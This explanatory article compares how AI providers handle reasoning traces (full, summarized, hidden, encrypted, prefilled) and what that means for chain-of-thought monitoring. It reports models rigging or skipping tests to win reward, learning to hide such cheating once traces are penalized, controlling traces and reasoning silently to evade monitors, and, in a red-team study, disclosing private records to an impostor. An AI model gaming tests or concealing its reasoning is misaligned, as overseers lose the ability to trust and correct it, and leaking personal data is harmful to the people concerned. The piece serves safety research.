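# Showing, Summarizing, Encrypting or Prefilling AI Reasoning: How Providers Design Their APIs and What Follows for Safety

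## How a reasoning model's text passes through an API

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out working notes before it answers. In these notes, called its reasoning trace or raw chain of thought, it restates the problem, tries an approach, checks the result and drops what fails. Most people use such a model through a product. The company that makes the product, the developer, connects its software to the model through an application programming interface (API). The company that runs the model, the provider, operates the API. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek are providers.

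Providers differ on who may read a model's reasoning trace. DeepSeek returns the full text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the original text and offer a summary, and all three can also send the developer an encrypted copy that only the provider can decrypt. Some APIs also let the developer write the first words of the model's reply. These choices affect how easily people can misuse a model and who can notice when it misbehaves.

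### One stream of tokens

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the next step starts from a text that is one token longer. If c stands for the text the model received and x₁ to xₙ for the tokens it adds, the probability of the whole reply is

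P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on everything to the left of it. Working notes therefore help because they are part of the text that shapes the model's answer. The formula also has no term for authorship, so a token that a developer typed influences the next one in the same way as a token that the model produced.

Special tokens divide this stream into parts. OpenAI documented its tokens when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models (anyone can download and run their parameters, and so can read and edit all their text). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a format in which markers show where each message starts and ends and whether it comes from the system, the developer, the user, the assistant (the model) or a tool. These labels matter because the models follow the system over the developer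 and the developer over the user when instructions conflict. Another marker assigns the message to a channel: "analysis" for the reasoning trace, "commentary" for calls to outside tools, and "final" for the answer to the user.

In an example from the model card, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The input ends just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues with the marker for the analysis channel and a five-word note that it needs the weather function. It then generates the markers that close this message and open another in the commentary channel, where it writes the function call.

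Traces "really are just text", as the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) remarks in *What Is Reasoning*, although the industry has made them sound exotic. When the model produces the analysis marker, a parser, which is a program that scans the stream for markers, sends the text that follows to a separate output. Model families use different markers, so the manual page *Reasoning Outputs* for vLLM, an open-source program that runs models, lists parsers by model family. The developer finds the trace in one field of the response and the answer in another.

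The difference between a visible trace and a hidden one can be a single setting. Customers of Cerebras, a company that hosts other firms' models, use one to choose whether the larger gpt-oss model returns the trace in its own field, runs it together with the answer with no separator, or leaves it out. The model still produces a hidden trace, and its tokens count towards the customer's usage. The parser depends on the model putting its reasoning in the right place, though, which is a habit from training. Ronacher has seen older models, with reasoning switched off, write their reasoning into a command-line tool instead.

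### One exchange under five designs

Suppose the user of a cooking app asks a 40-token question about how to adapt a recipe for four people to serve seven. The model writes a 2,000-token reasoning trace, including a false start or two, and then a 150-token answer. These numbers are invented, but their proportions are plausible. In a sample bill in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, and OpenAI says a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

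Under the full-trace design, the developer receives all 2,150 tokens as readable text. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a response with two fields, one for the trace and one for the answer. The app can display the trace, store it, search it for mistakes or discard it. The developer can also edit its own copy, and where the API accepts traces in later requests, the developer's code writes the trace field as plain text.

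The summary design replaces the trace with a shorter account, of perhaps 100 tokens in the cooking example. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model from the one the developer called writes Anthropic's summaries, and the reasoning model never receives them. OpenAI supplies summaries only on request, and may first require the developer's organization to verify its identity. In one of OpenAI's samples, the model is asked for the capital of France and answers in six words, while the summary above the answer is a first-person paragraph about whether to add a touch of Parisian charm. The developer pays for the 2,000 tokens of the original trace, not the 100 of the summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same billing rule for Google's models.

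An API can also return no reasoning text. The app then gets only its 150-token answer and, at OpenAI, a count of the reasoning tokens behind it. The developer pays the same as if the reasoning were shown. If the developer sets the length limit too low, the model can use all the allowed tokens on reasoning before it starts the answer, and the developer pays for those tokens but receives no readable text. Most APIs still let the developer control the amount of reasoning through an effort setting and a cap on total length.

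The encrypted block is useful because many of these interfaces are stateless, meaning that they keep no memory between requests. When the cook asks a follow-up question, the app has to send the first question and answer again along with it. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer may write the earlier replies in this history instead of using the model's own.

A model often doesn't need the old trace to answer a simple follow-up, and DeepSeek's API ignores it if the developer sends it. The trace matters more when the model uses tools. In a worked example from DeepSeek, a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model reasons that it needs today's date and calls a date function. The response then ends, and the developer's software has to run the function and send the result in a new request. The model works out tomorrow's date, calls the weather function, and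 stops again. Answering one question therefore takes three requests, and without the earlier trace, the model would receive the date with no record of why it had called the date function. For this reason, DeepSeek rejects requests with tools if the earlier reasoning is missing.

The developer must send the trace back, which is a problem for a provider that wants to hide it. The provider could instead keep the trace on its own servers. OpenAI and Google offer this option, where the developer sends only a reference to the previous response, and Anthropic is testing it. But some customers have agreements under which the provider retains none of their data. For these customers, the provider turns the trace into ciphertext (text that is unreadable without a key). The developer stores this encrypted reasoning block and sends it back, and the provider decrypts it for the model. OpenAI calls the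 field "encrypted content", and Anthropic and Google call theirs a signature.

The developer can store such a block, return it or, in some cases, drop it, but must not edit it. Providers may also restrict a block to the conversation, account or model that produced it. On models that keep earlier reasoning in context, returning the block costs money because the decrypted trace counts as input. If the cook's follow-up question is 30 tokens long, the second request has 220 input tokens without the old trace and 2,220 with it.

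With prefill, the developer writes the start of the model's turn, whereas the other designs concern what the developer can read. The model continues from that text as if the words were its own. For the cooking app, the text might be "For seven people you need:", which guarantees that the reply opens with the list. Anthropic's documentation gives a shorter example, a multiple-choice question on the Latin for "ant". The developer prefills the answer up to an opening bracket, and the model supplies the letter C, using one output token. A newer Claude model, which does not accept prefill and reasons first, uses 32 output tokens to give the same letter.

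Using prefill on the older Claude models that accept it turns off the reasoning trace for that request. Open-weight models have no such rule, so whoever runs one can also write the beginning of the trace. For example, Ronacher describes how DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek models, routinely turns reasoning on by prefilling the marker that opens a trace and off by prefilling the marker that closes one.

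For the cooking question, the five designs compare as follows. The 40 input tokens of the question come on top in every row.

| Design | The developer receives | The developer pays for | The developer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Trace and answer, 2,150 readable tokens | 2,150 output tokens | Its own copy of the trace, and on some APIs the text it sends back |
| Summary | About 100 tokens of summary, and the answer | 2,150 output tokens | Whether to ask for a summary |
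| Nothing | The answer, often with a token count | 2,150 output tokens | The effort setting and the length limit |
| Encrypted block | Ciphertext and the answer | 2,150 output tokens, plus input tokens if the trace goes back to the model | Whether to return the block, within limits |
| Prefill allowed (older Claude models) | The continuation of its own opening words | The prefill as input, the continuation as output, no trace | The start of the model's turn |

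One API can combine several of these designs. Each reasoning step from Google's Gemini models comes with an encrypted signature and, if the developer requests it, a summary. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, returns the encrypted trace with either a summary or an empty field, as the developer chooses, and accepts prefill when reasoning is turned off. Calling an API "closed" or "open" is therefore not very informative without knowing which settings are in use.

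### Who reads the text

The user, the developer, the provider and any outside evaluator see different amounts of the cook's exchange. The user sees what the app displays, probably just the answer. The developer sees whatever the API returns. The provider's systems handle the full text in every design, at least while the model is running, so the provider can search traces for signs of trouble even when nobody else can read them. An outside evaluator is an independent tester, such as a government institute or a research group, that examines a model for dangerous abilities or conduct. It gets the same access as any paying developer unless the provider grants more.

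Some of these readers may be hostile. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Researchers measure jailbreaks by their attack success rate, the share of test attempts that obtain the forbidden output. The API's design determines which parts of the stream an attacker can write and which parts the API returns. If it returns the reasoning trace, the attacker may find details there that the final answer leaves out.

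Distillation means training one model on the outputs or reasoning traces of another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a cheap way for a "student" model to gain abilities from a stronger "teacher", and notes that it can spread advanced abilities even from models whose parameters are secret. In the cooking example, adding the trace to the answer gives the student 2,150 tokens to learn from instead of 150, and the added tokens include the method. Some providers don't object to distillation. DeepSeek once advertised access to the trace as a way for developers to "view, display, and distill it".

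The remaining two terms describe how useful a trace is to someone watching for misbehavior. Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can tell whether the model is misbehaving. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives a more general definition, from Guan and colleagues (2026): "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". The monitor may be a person or another model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides monitorability into legibility (whether a human can follow the trace) and coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output).

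Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what actually produced the answer. An unfaithful trace can still help a monitor catch misbehavior. For example, a coding model might delete a failing test instead of repairing the program, and its trace might mention the deletion but give a false reason for it. A monitor looking for deleted tests would still catch the deletion, even though the trace is unfaithful about the motive. A summary can also misreport a trace that was itself accurate.

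A provider's choice of design thus affects safety in four ways. It changes how easily people can misuse the model, whether to obtain forbidden output or to copy its abilities. It determines what outsiders can oversee without relying on the provider's word. It limits what researchers can study about how models reason. It also affects how well anyone, including the provider, can detect misbehavior by the model. These effects can conflict, because the 2,000 readable tokens that would let an outside evaluator check the model's reasoning are also the ones that a competitor would most like to train on.

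## OpenAI's hidden reasoning and what it lets the company detect

When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024, it hid the model's reasoning traces from customers. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), includes o1-preview's traces for several difficult problems to show what the model can do. Two short paragraphs near the end explain why customers would get a model-generated summary instead.

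Most of the explanation concerns monitoring. OpenAI wrote that if a trace is faithful and legible, the company can "read the mind" of the model, and might one day search traces for signs that the model is manipulating a user. This only works if the model can express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the trace to follow company policy or suit users' preferences. OpenAI also did not want users to see an "unaligned chain of thought", which a trace without such training might be.

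OpenAI's announcement mentions user experience and competitive advantage once each, in a list of factors the company weighed, without explaining either or saying how much it counted. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took competitive advantage to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their models on reasoning it had paid to develop. The same worry is behind OpenAI's later defenses against distillation. It is less clear what OpenAI meant by user experience. The company may have meant that a few thousand tokens of false starts make poor reading, or that some of them might be offensive.

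OpenAI admitted that the decision had disadvantages, and said it was teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in the answer. Willison, who builds software on language models, was still "not at all happy". Developers also paid for every token of the trace but did not receive the summary that users saw, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum.

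OpenAI has since given developers summaries and encrypted traces, but the original traces of its commercial models have stayed hidden, including those of GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, reports that up to 80% of the summaries were missing when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Astra through long simulated cyberattacks. AISI had intended to use those summaries for its own monitoring.

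OpenAI's use of the traces has changed more. In 2024, the company wanted to keep the option of monitoring them. With Astra, an automated monitor reads traces, actions and outputs whenever a customer's request involves tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions the "significant compute cost" of running it.

### The argument for leaving traces alone

Reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. The score normally depends on the answer or finished work. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that training then shapes the trace only indirectly, through the trace's contribution to a good result. A trace can therefore contain things the model has been trained to keep out of its answers, such as an intent to misbehave.

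There is also a reason to expect that intent in readable form. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a paper that OpenAI published in March 2025, note that models first learn from human writing, so the notes that help them most are likely to be in ordinary language. Their example is a coding model that can either build a feature properly or rig the tests that check it. Once its trace contains a sentence about skipping some tests because the task looks hard, the likely result is

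P(rig the tests | trace) > P(build the feature | trace)

A model that benefits from planning in its trace also leaves the plan where a monitor can read it.

Publishing the trace would disturb this arrangement. If a user asks for help with a dangerous chemical, the model may go over hazardous details in its trace before it decides to refuse. A user who can read the trace sees those details despite the refusal, so the provider has to make the trace comply with policy too, and the most direct way to do that is to train it. But a grader that penalizes bad sentences can't distinguish a model that has dropped a bad plan from one that has just stopped writing it down. OpenAI avoids this problem by keeping the trace private and having a separate model write a presentable version for users.

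But OpenAI has shaped its models' traces to some extent from the start. The o1 announcement describes how the company taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them in the trace. OpenAI credits this training with a large gain in resistance to jailbreaks. On one standard test, o1-preview scored 0.84, against 0.22 for GPT-4o, an older model that writes no trace. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how such training on example traces affects monitorability. In the o1 system card, OpenAI was "wary" that traces might not be fully legible and faithful even then.

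### Catching a model that cheats on coding tests

Baker and colleagues used a real training run to test whether traces help a monitor. The model, from the same family as o1, was OpenAI's most advanced at the time. It was trained on programming tasks and rewarded when its finished code passed a set of automated tests. This setup encourages reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In one case, the model wrote in its trace that a genuine solution was "hard", considered a way to "fudge" it, and decided to make a verification function return "true" whatever the input.

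Two hacks spread to nearly every task in the run. In one, the model made the program exit before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised an error that made the test software skip tests. Both hacks leave recognizable strings in the code, so the researchers could find them with a text search. They used the results to grade two monitors, each of which was GPT-4o with instructions to look for cheating. One monitor read the model's actions and outputs, and the other also read its reasoning trace.

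| What the monitor read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both hacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and trace | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Recall is the share of actual hacks that a monitor flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct. The precision figures are probably too low, because the monitors were meant to flag any kind of cheating, while the text search covered only these two hacks.

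The gap between 60% and 95% is the best-known evidence that hidden traces are useful, but these hacks were also visible in the code, where a text search could find them. The monitor without the trace still missed many of them, so the trace made the cheating easier to notice, which is very useful when nobody knows what to search for. The result is less informative about misbehavior that leaves no mark in a model's actions. For example, if a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, its actions may look like honest failure, and only the trace could show that the failure was deliberate.

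The monitor also flagged less obvious cheating, such as writing empty placeholder functions because the tests checked little, recovering the reference solution from leftover files, or creating a replacement for a whole software library to get past a check. The researchers seldom found a hack in programming tasks that the monitor had missed, though they describe this as an impression rather than a systematic count. They noticed the early exits at the same time as the monitor, but it flagged the skipped tests before they did. They fixed the flaw after each discovery, and the hack quickly disappeared from the run.

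GPT-4o was a much weaker programmer than the model it was monitoring, and even the smaller GPT-4o-mini caught some of the cheating. If a weak model can supervise a strong one by reading its reasoning, a company can use a model it already trusts to check one it doesn't yet trust.

### Penalizing the trace

A monitor that can recognize cheating in a trace could also be used in training, to penalize the model for every trace the monitor flags. Baker and colleagues did this with a less advanced model in a second experiment. The model was able to edit the tests, but they told it not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed the tests but failed once they undid the model's changes to them.

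Without the penalty, the model cheated increasingly as training went on, and its traces showed this openly. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the trace caught almost every case. The researchers then trained another copy that earned its reward only if the code passed and the trace did not set off the monitor. This copy wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. In a typical example, the trace covers some sensible repairs and which files to check, but the model then changes a test so that it passes automatically.

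Early in training, the penalty improved the model with no visible harm. About a quarter of the way through, cheating began to rise quickly as a share of the solutions that got past the monitor. The researchers could see this because they had built tasks where cheating was easy to measure. On ordinary tasks, a company would see the monitor raise fewer alarms and might conclude that the model had improved. The researchers therefore recommend leaving the trace out of the reward and accepting a "monitorability tax", which could mean a slightly weaker model or higher running costs.

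This experiment is good evidence against training on the verdicts of a cheating monitor, but weaker evidence about the case OpenAI had in mind when it hid o1's traces. It didn't test whether training traces to be polite, or to leave out hazardous chemistry, also removes signs of cheating. It seems reasonable to fear that it would, since training traces to be generally acceptable would also penalize a sentence about rigging a test. The hacks were also so simple that the model could carry them out without planning them in writing, which may be harder with more complicated ones.

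Two studies from October 2026 suggest that some ways of training the trace are not harmful. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains traces to be informative about what the model will do. The method restored much of the monitorability that models had lost through earlier training, including some models that the researchers had trained against a monitor. It also made undamaged models easier to monitor on three benchmarks. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) likewise argues that better monitors are not enough and that traces need to contain more of the information relevant to the decision. If these methods work on the largest models, the rule against training traces would narrow to a rule against rewarding them for how they look, and providers might reward traces for how much they reveal.

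### Graders that read traces by accident

OpenAI also has to enforce its policy throughout a complicated training process. In May 2026, Micah Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI disclosed that the company had partly failed to do this, because some of the graders, the models that score attempts during reinforcement learning, could see the traces they were supposed to ignore. OpenAI found the mistake with a new automated system that searched its past training runs for this kind of leak. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts.

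OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an independent AI safety group, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026). OpenAI had reason to think the damage was slight, because access to the trace made no easily measured difference to the grader's scores, and the models' results on monitorability tests stayed about the same through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the monitorability score unaffected.

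Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern from the news. The remaining concern is about rare events that neither check would detect. Suppose that the trace mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and that the grader marked these attempts down. This would affect about 15 attempts in every million (the review says 150 because of a misplaced decimal point), too few to show up in average scores. But frontier training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals. Redwood Research put the chance that the models had learned to suppress something of this kind at perhaps 3%. The monitorability score could stay constant and a monitor might still catch harmful actions, but OpenAI would have lost evidence about the model's goals.

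OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately exposed traces to graders. All but one involved more samples than the accident had affected, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties, but thought that rare admissions might respond differently. It could not settle this because the size of OpenAI's training runs is a trade secret. The review says that a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively would have no reason to be convinced.

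Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale, exposing traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for three of its models. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research blamed the error on poor procedures. OpenAI's graders saw traces that its customers could not, so hiding traces from the public removes one motive for training on them but does not keep them out of the reward.

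### What a trace leaves out

Even a reasoning trace that was never graded during training can omit something that influenced the answer. To test for this, researchers often ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and check whether the trace mentions the hint when the answer changes. According to *Learning to Be Monitored*, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, found that hints can change a model's answer without being acknowledged in its reasoning.

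*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* tested four open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families. It distinguished three levels at which a model can need its trace to reach the answer, and found monitoring failures at all three. The paper was testing the objection that the models in hint studies didn't need their traces. On this view, a model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification if the question is easy enough to answer directly, but a harder task would force the real reasoning into the open. The objection is fair for many hint studies, and it fits Baker and colleagues' remark that complicated hacks may be hard to carry out without explicit reasoning.

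OpenAI's answer has been to measure the problem regularly. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced a set of tests that the company now uses in its system cards. In each test a model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. Some tests change the input, as with the hints, and ask whether the change influenced the answer. Others use problems with few possible solutions and ask which steps the model took. A third group asks about a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated. The score combines two rates:

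score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of cheats and clears 80% of honest attempts scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every cheat but scores zero because it clears no honest attempts. Most leading models were fairly but not perfectly easy to monitor by these tests, and longer traces generally made them easier to monitor.

### The decline in 2026

GPT-6 Astra did worse on these tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier OpenAI model that Astra's system card compares it with. OpenAI found that monitors reading Astra's trace, either alone or together with its actions, were less accurate at most trace lengths. Much of the difference arose because Astra writes shorter traces, more often leaves them empty or nearly empty, and tends to omit the evidence that a monitor needs. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote long traces.

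In one set of health questions, the researchers' change to the input still shifted Astra's answers, while Astra gave reasons in its traces that seemed independent of the change. The hint studies found the same pattern, which now appears in a leading commercial model. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, where Sol had written that it was bypassing the rule. OpenAI doesn't take this wording as proof of deliberate concealment. Monitors given only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them.

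Another measure is whether a model can control its trace when asked. A model that can't do this probably can't use its trace to mislead anyone. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were bad at controlling their traces and called this good news. In the standard test, a model must solve a problem while following a rule about its trace, such as using only lowercase letters. On traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%. In one sample, Astra obeyed an instruction not to think about a trivia question, filled its trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk, and still answered correctly.

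That sample also shows how much Astra can do without written reasoning. AISI measures this ability with mathematics problems, and reports how long a strong student would need for the hardest ones a model can reliably solve without writing out its reasoning. Before Astra's release, it estimated 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. By December the estimate was about 40 minutes, against at most 6 for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Reasoning done this way does not appear in the trace, so monitors cannot read it there.

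AISI published those findings on December 2, 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In tests by both AISI and OpenAI, recent models also evaded monitors more often than earlier ones when researchers told them to try. AISI likewise tested whether models can control their reasoning traces by explicitly instructing them to do so, and it has no figures on how often models control their traces in ordinary use. Models also still have difficulty controlling very long traces.

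OpenAI's explanation for the trend came in November. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looked at two warning signs, reasoning ability without a trace and control over the trace, and asked which parts of training increase them. The first rises as a model gets better at predicting text during pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns from a huge collection of documents. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

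perplexity = P(x₁, …, xₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and every developer tries to reduce it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathered further evidence of the same link and called on all leading companies to publish their figures. Some architectural changes also improve a model's ability to reason without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase control over the trace. Wang and colleagues call both signs imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

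If they're right, the decline has little to do with who can read the traces. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of traces. Hiding the traces was meant to protect them from that kind of training and may have done so, but on this view ordinary progress in pretraining made them less informative anyway. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) questions whether progress explains the whole drop. Its strongest evidence is that control over the trace increased over the course of reinforcement learning in Astra, whereas it decreased with further training in OpenAI's March results. Astra also uses some "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more computation before it writes each token. OpenAI considers the effect on monitorability minimal so far.

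The same commentary quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI still relies on it, including for some of the evidence that Astra is safe. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but OpenAI also found that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information, which would lower the number of flags even if the two models behaved the same.

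### Whether untrained traces have to be hidden

OpenAI's 2024 announcement claimed that a provider should not train traces to look acceptable and must therefore hide them. Experiments with penalized traces support the first claim. The second doesn't follow from the first alone, because a provider could publish its traces and keep them out of the reward. OpenAI's argument for hiding traces therefore also depends on its stated unwillingness to let users see an unaligned trace.

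That refusal is partly about misuse. A trace that explains a dangerous synthesis before the model declines to help is a hazard, and an attacker would look there first. A separate filter could reduce this risk without training the trace, by withholding it on dangerous subjects and showing it for questions about recipes or spreadsheets. Filters make mistakes, especially on long traces, but their decisions don't have to be part of the model's reward. Baker and colleagues tried something similar when they used their monitor to reject a finished model's attempts instead of training the model against the monitor.

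Companies have a competitive reason to hide reasoning traces whether or not anyone trains them, so that reason does not strengthen the safety argument. User experience might justify showing a summary by default, but users could still have a button that reveals the original.

A more serious argument for hiding traces is that showing them to users gives companies an incentive to start training them. Baker and colleagues list this incentive first. A provider that publishes its traces will get complaints about rude, alarming or mistaken passages, and each complaint is a reason to clean them up. The pressure can also be indirect, because companies often train models on users' choices between two responses. If users have read the traces, their choices will reward the more agreeable trace. To prevent this, a provider would have to collect ratings only from people who saw only the answer. OpenAI's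 design doesn't fully avoid this problem, since Baker and colleagues point out that a summary can influence users' choices in the same way.

These predictions about companies are plausible, but OpenAI has not shown that a provider that displays traces will inevitably train them. It has published the gpt-oss models, whose traces anyone can read, so it does not treat display as unacceptable in every case. Hiding traces also makes it harder to check a promise not to train them. When OpenAI accidentally exposed traces to its graders, the company's own software found the error, and outsiders had to judge the damage from the evidence OpenAI chose to share. With public traces, researchers could at least compare one model with the next and notice if a kind of admission stopped appearing.

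## DeepSeek-R1 and other models that show their full reasoning

In January 2025, four months after OpenAI hid the reasoning traces of o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of similar ability. DeepSeek's API returned R1's complete reasoning trace with each answer. The company also published the model's weights (its parameters), so anyone with enough hardware could run R1 without DeepSeek's involvement.

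### How DeepSeek trained and released R1

The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), begins with an experimental version called R1-Zero. A prompt told R1-Zero to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Training rewarded it for correct answers and for using the tags, and the content of the trace did not count. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and a formula compared each attempt's reward rᵢ with those of the whole group:

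Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one zero. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. A applies to the whole attempt, including the trace.

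R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces grew much longer, and it suddenly began to write "wait" far more often as it reviewed its steps. But the traces were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several further stages, which made its traces more conversational and its answers more useful outside mathematics and programming.

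The full model has 671 billion parameters, too many for most laboratories to run. DeepSeek also released smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that it had trained to reason like R1. Much of the later research used these.

DeepSeek's first API let developers read the model's full reasoning trace. According to DeepSeek's guide to that API, a request that included an old trace produced an error, and the model could not call tools. The current API, for DeepSeek's V4 models, still returns the full trace but also supports tools, and requests that use tools must now include the old traces.

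### Open-weight models after R1

The maker of an open-weight model cannot hide the reasoning trace from whoever runs it. Alibaba's Qwen3 puts its trace between plain tags, and developers can switch reasoning on or off, according to *Reasoning Parser*, a manual page for LightLLM, a program that runs models. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) prints a readable trace in which Kimi K3, a recent Moonshot AI model, works through a physics problem about photons in a ring of optical cavities. Google summarizes the reasoning of its Gemini models, but anyone can read the traces of its open-weight Gemma 4 models.

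OpenAI made the same exception for gpt-oss in August 2025. It says in the model card that it put no direct training pressure on these models' traces, because there is evidence that models under such pressure can learn to hide misbehavior. It hoped that developers would build their own monitors and that researchers would study the traces. But traces left untrained in this way can contain false statements and language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, so OpenAI advises developers not to show them to users "without further filtering, moderation, or summarization".

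OpenAI filters or summarizes the reasoning trace in its own products. With gpt-oss, any filter or summarizing model has to come from the developer, who can choose not to add one. The label on the analysis channel marks the trace as unsuitable for display, but an app can ignore it.

An app can also display a trace by accident. When reasoning models appeared, the interface that most of the industry had copied from OpenAI had no field for reasoning, so each provider chose its own way to return it, according to *Standardized Reasoning Content*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog. On Google Cloud, the answer field for DeepSeek-V3.1, a successor to R1, starts with the trace, followed by a closing tag and then the answer. An app that prints this field unchanged shows its users the whole trace. Other developers leave the trace out on purpose, with settings like the one Cerebras offers for gpt-oss and GLM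 5.3 Flash, so many people who use an open-weight model never see its reasoning.

### What researchers learn from full traces

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) say in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that OpenAI's secrecy about o1 had kept outside researchers from studying its reasoning in depth. With R1, they could read every step. They divided its traces into stages and found that R1 consistently defines the problem, breaks it down to reach a first solution, and then goes back over that solution, often several times, before it answers. In many of the later passes, R1 re-examines an approach it has already considered, which the researchers call rumination.

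They also compared the length of R1's traces with its accuracy on mathematics problems. For each problem, R1 was most accurate within a certain range of lengths and substantially less accurate when its traces were longer. R1 was bad at keeping to a length requested in the prompt, but a fixed token limit cut costs considerably with little loss of accuracy. The researchers later found a similar best range for Qwen3 and gpt-oss, although gpt-oss has a very different reasoning pattern from the other two.

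Researchers could do some of this work with hidden traces, because they can tell from a count of reasoning tokens that a model reasoned for too long. But they need the text to see that it spent the time rechecking one idea.

Traces can also show why a model failed. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested open-weight models as assistants for a hospital, a tax office and similar services. Each assistant held invented records of three people and had instructions to disclose personal data only to the person it concerned. In one experiment, the rule also allowed disclosure to a registered representative. When a user claimed to be the representative but had logged in as someone else, Qwen3 8B disclosed the record in 91% of cases. In its trace, the model noticed the mismatch but found a reason to dismiss it. Gemma 4 and the larger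 Olmo 3 reasoning model compared the two identities and disclosed the record in at most 6% of cases. Qwen3's trace suggests that the model needs a firmer rule, or better, that ordinary software should check the login before the model sees the record. A developer who saw only the answers might suspect instead that the model had overlooked the login.

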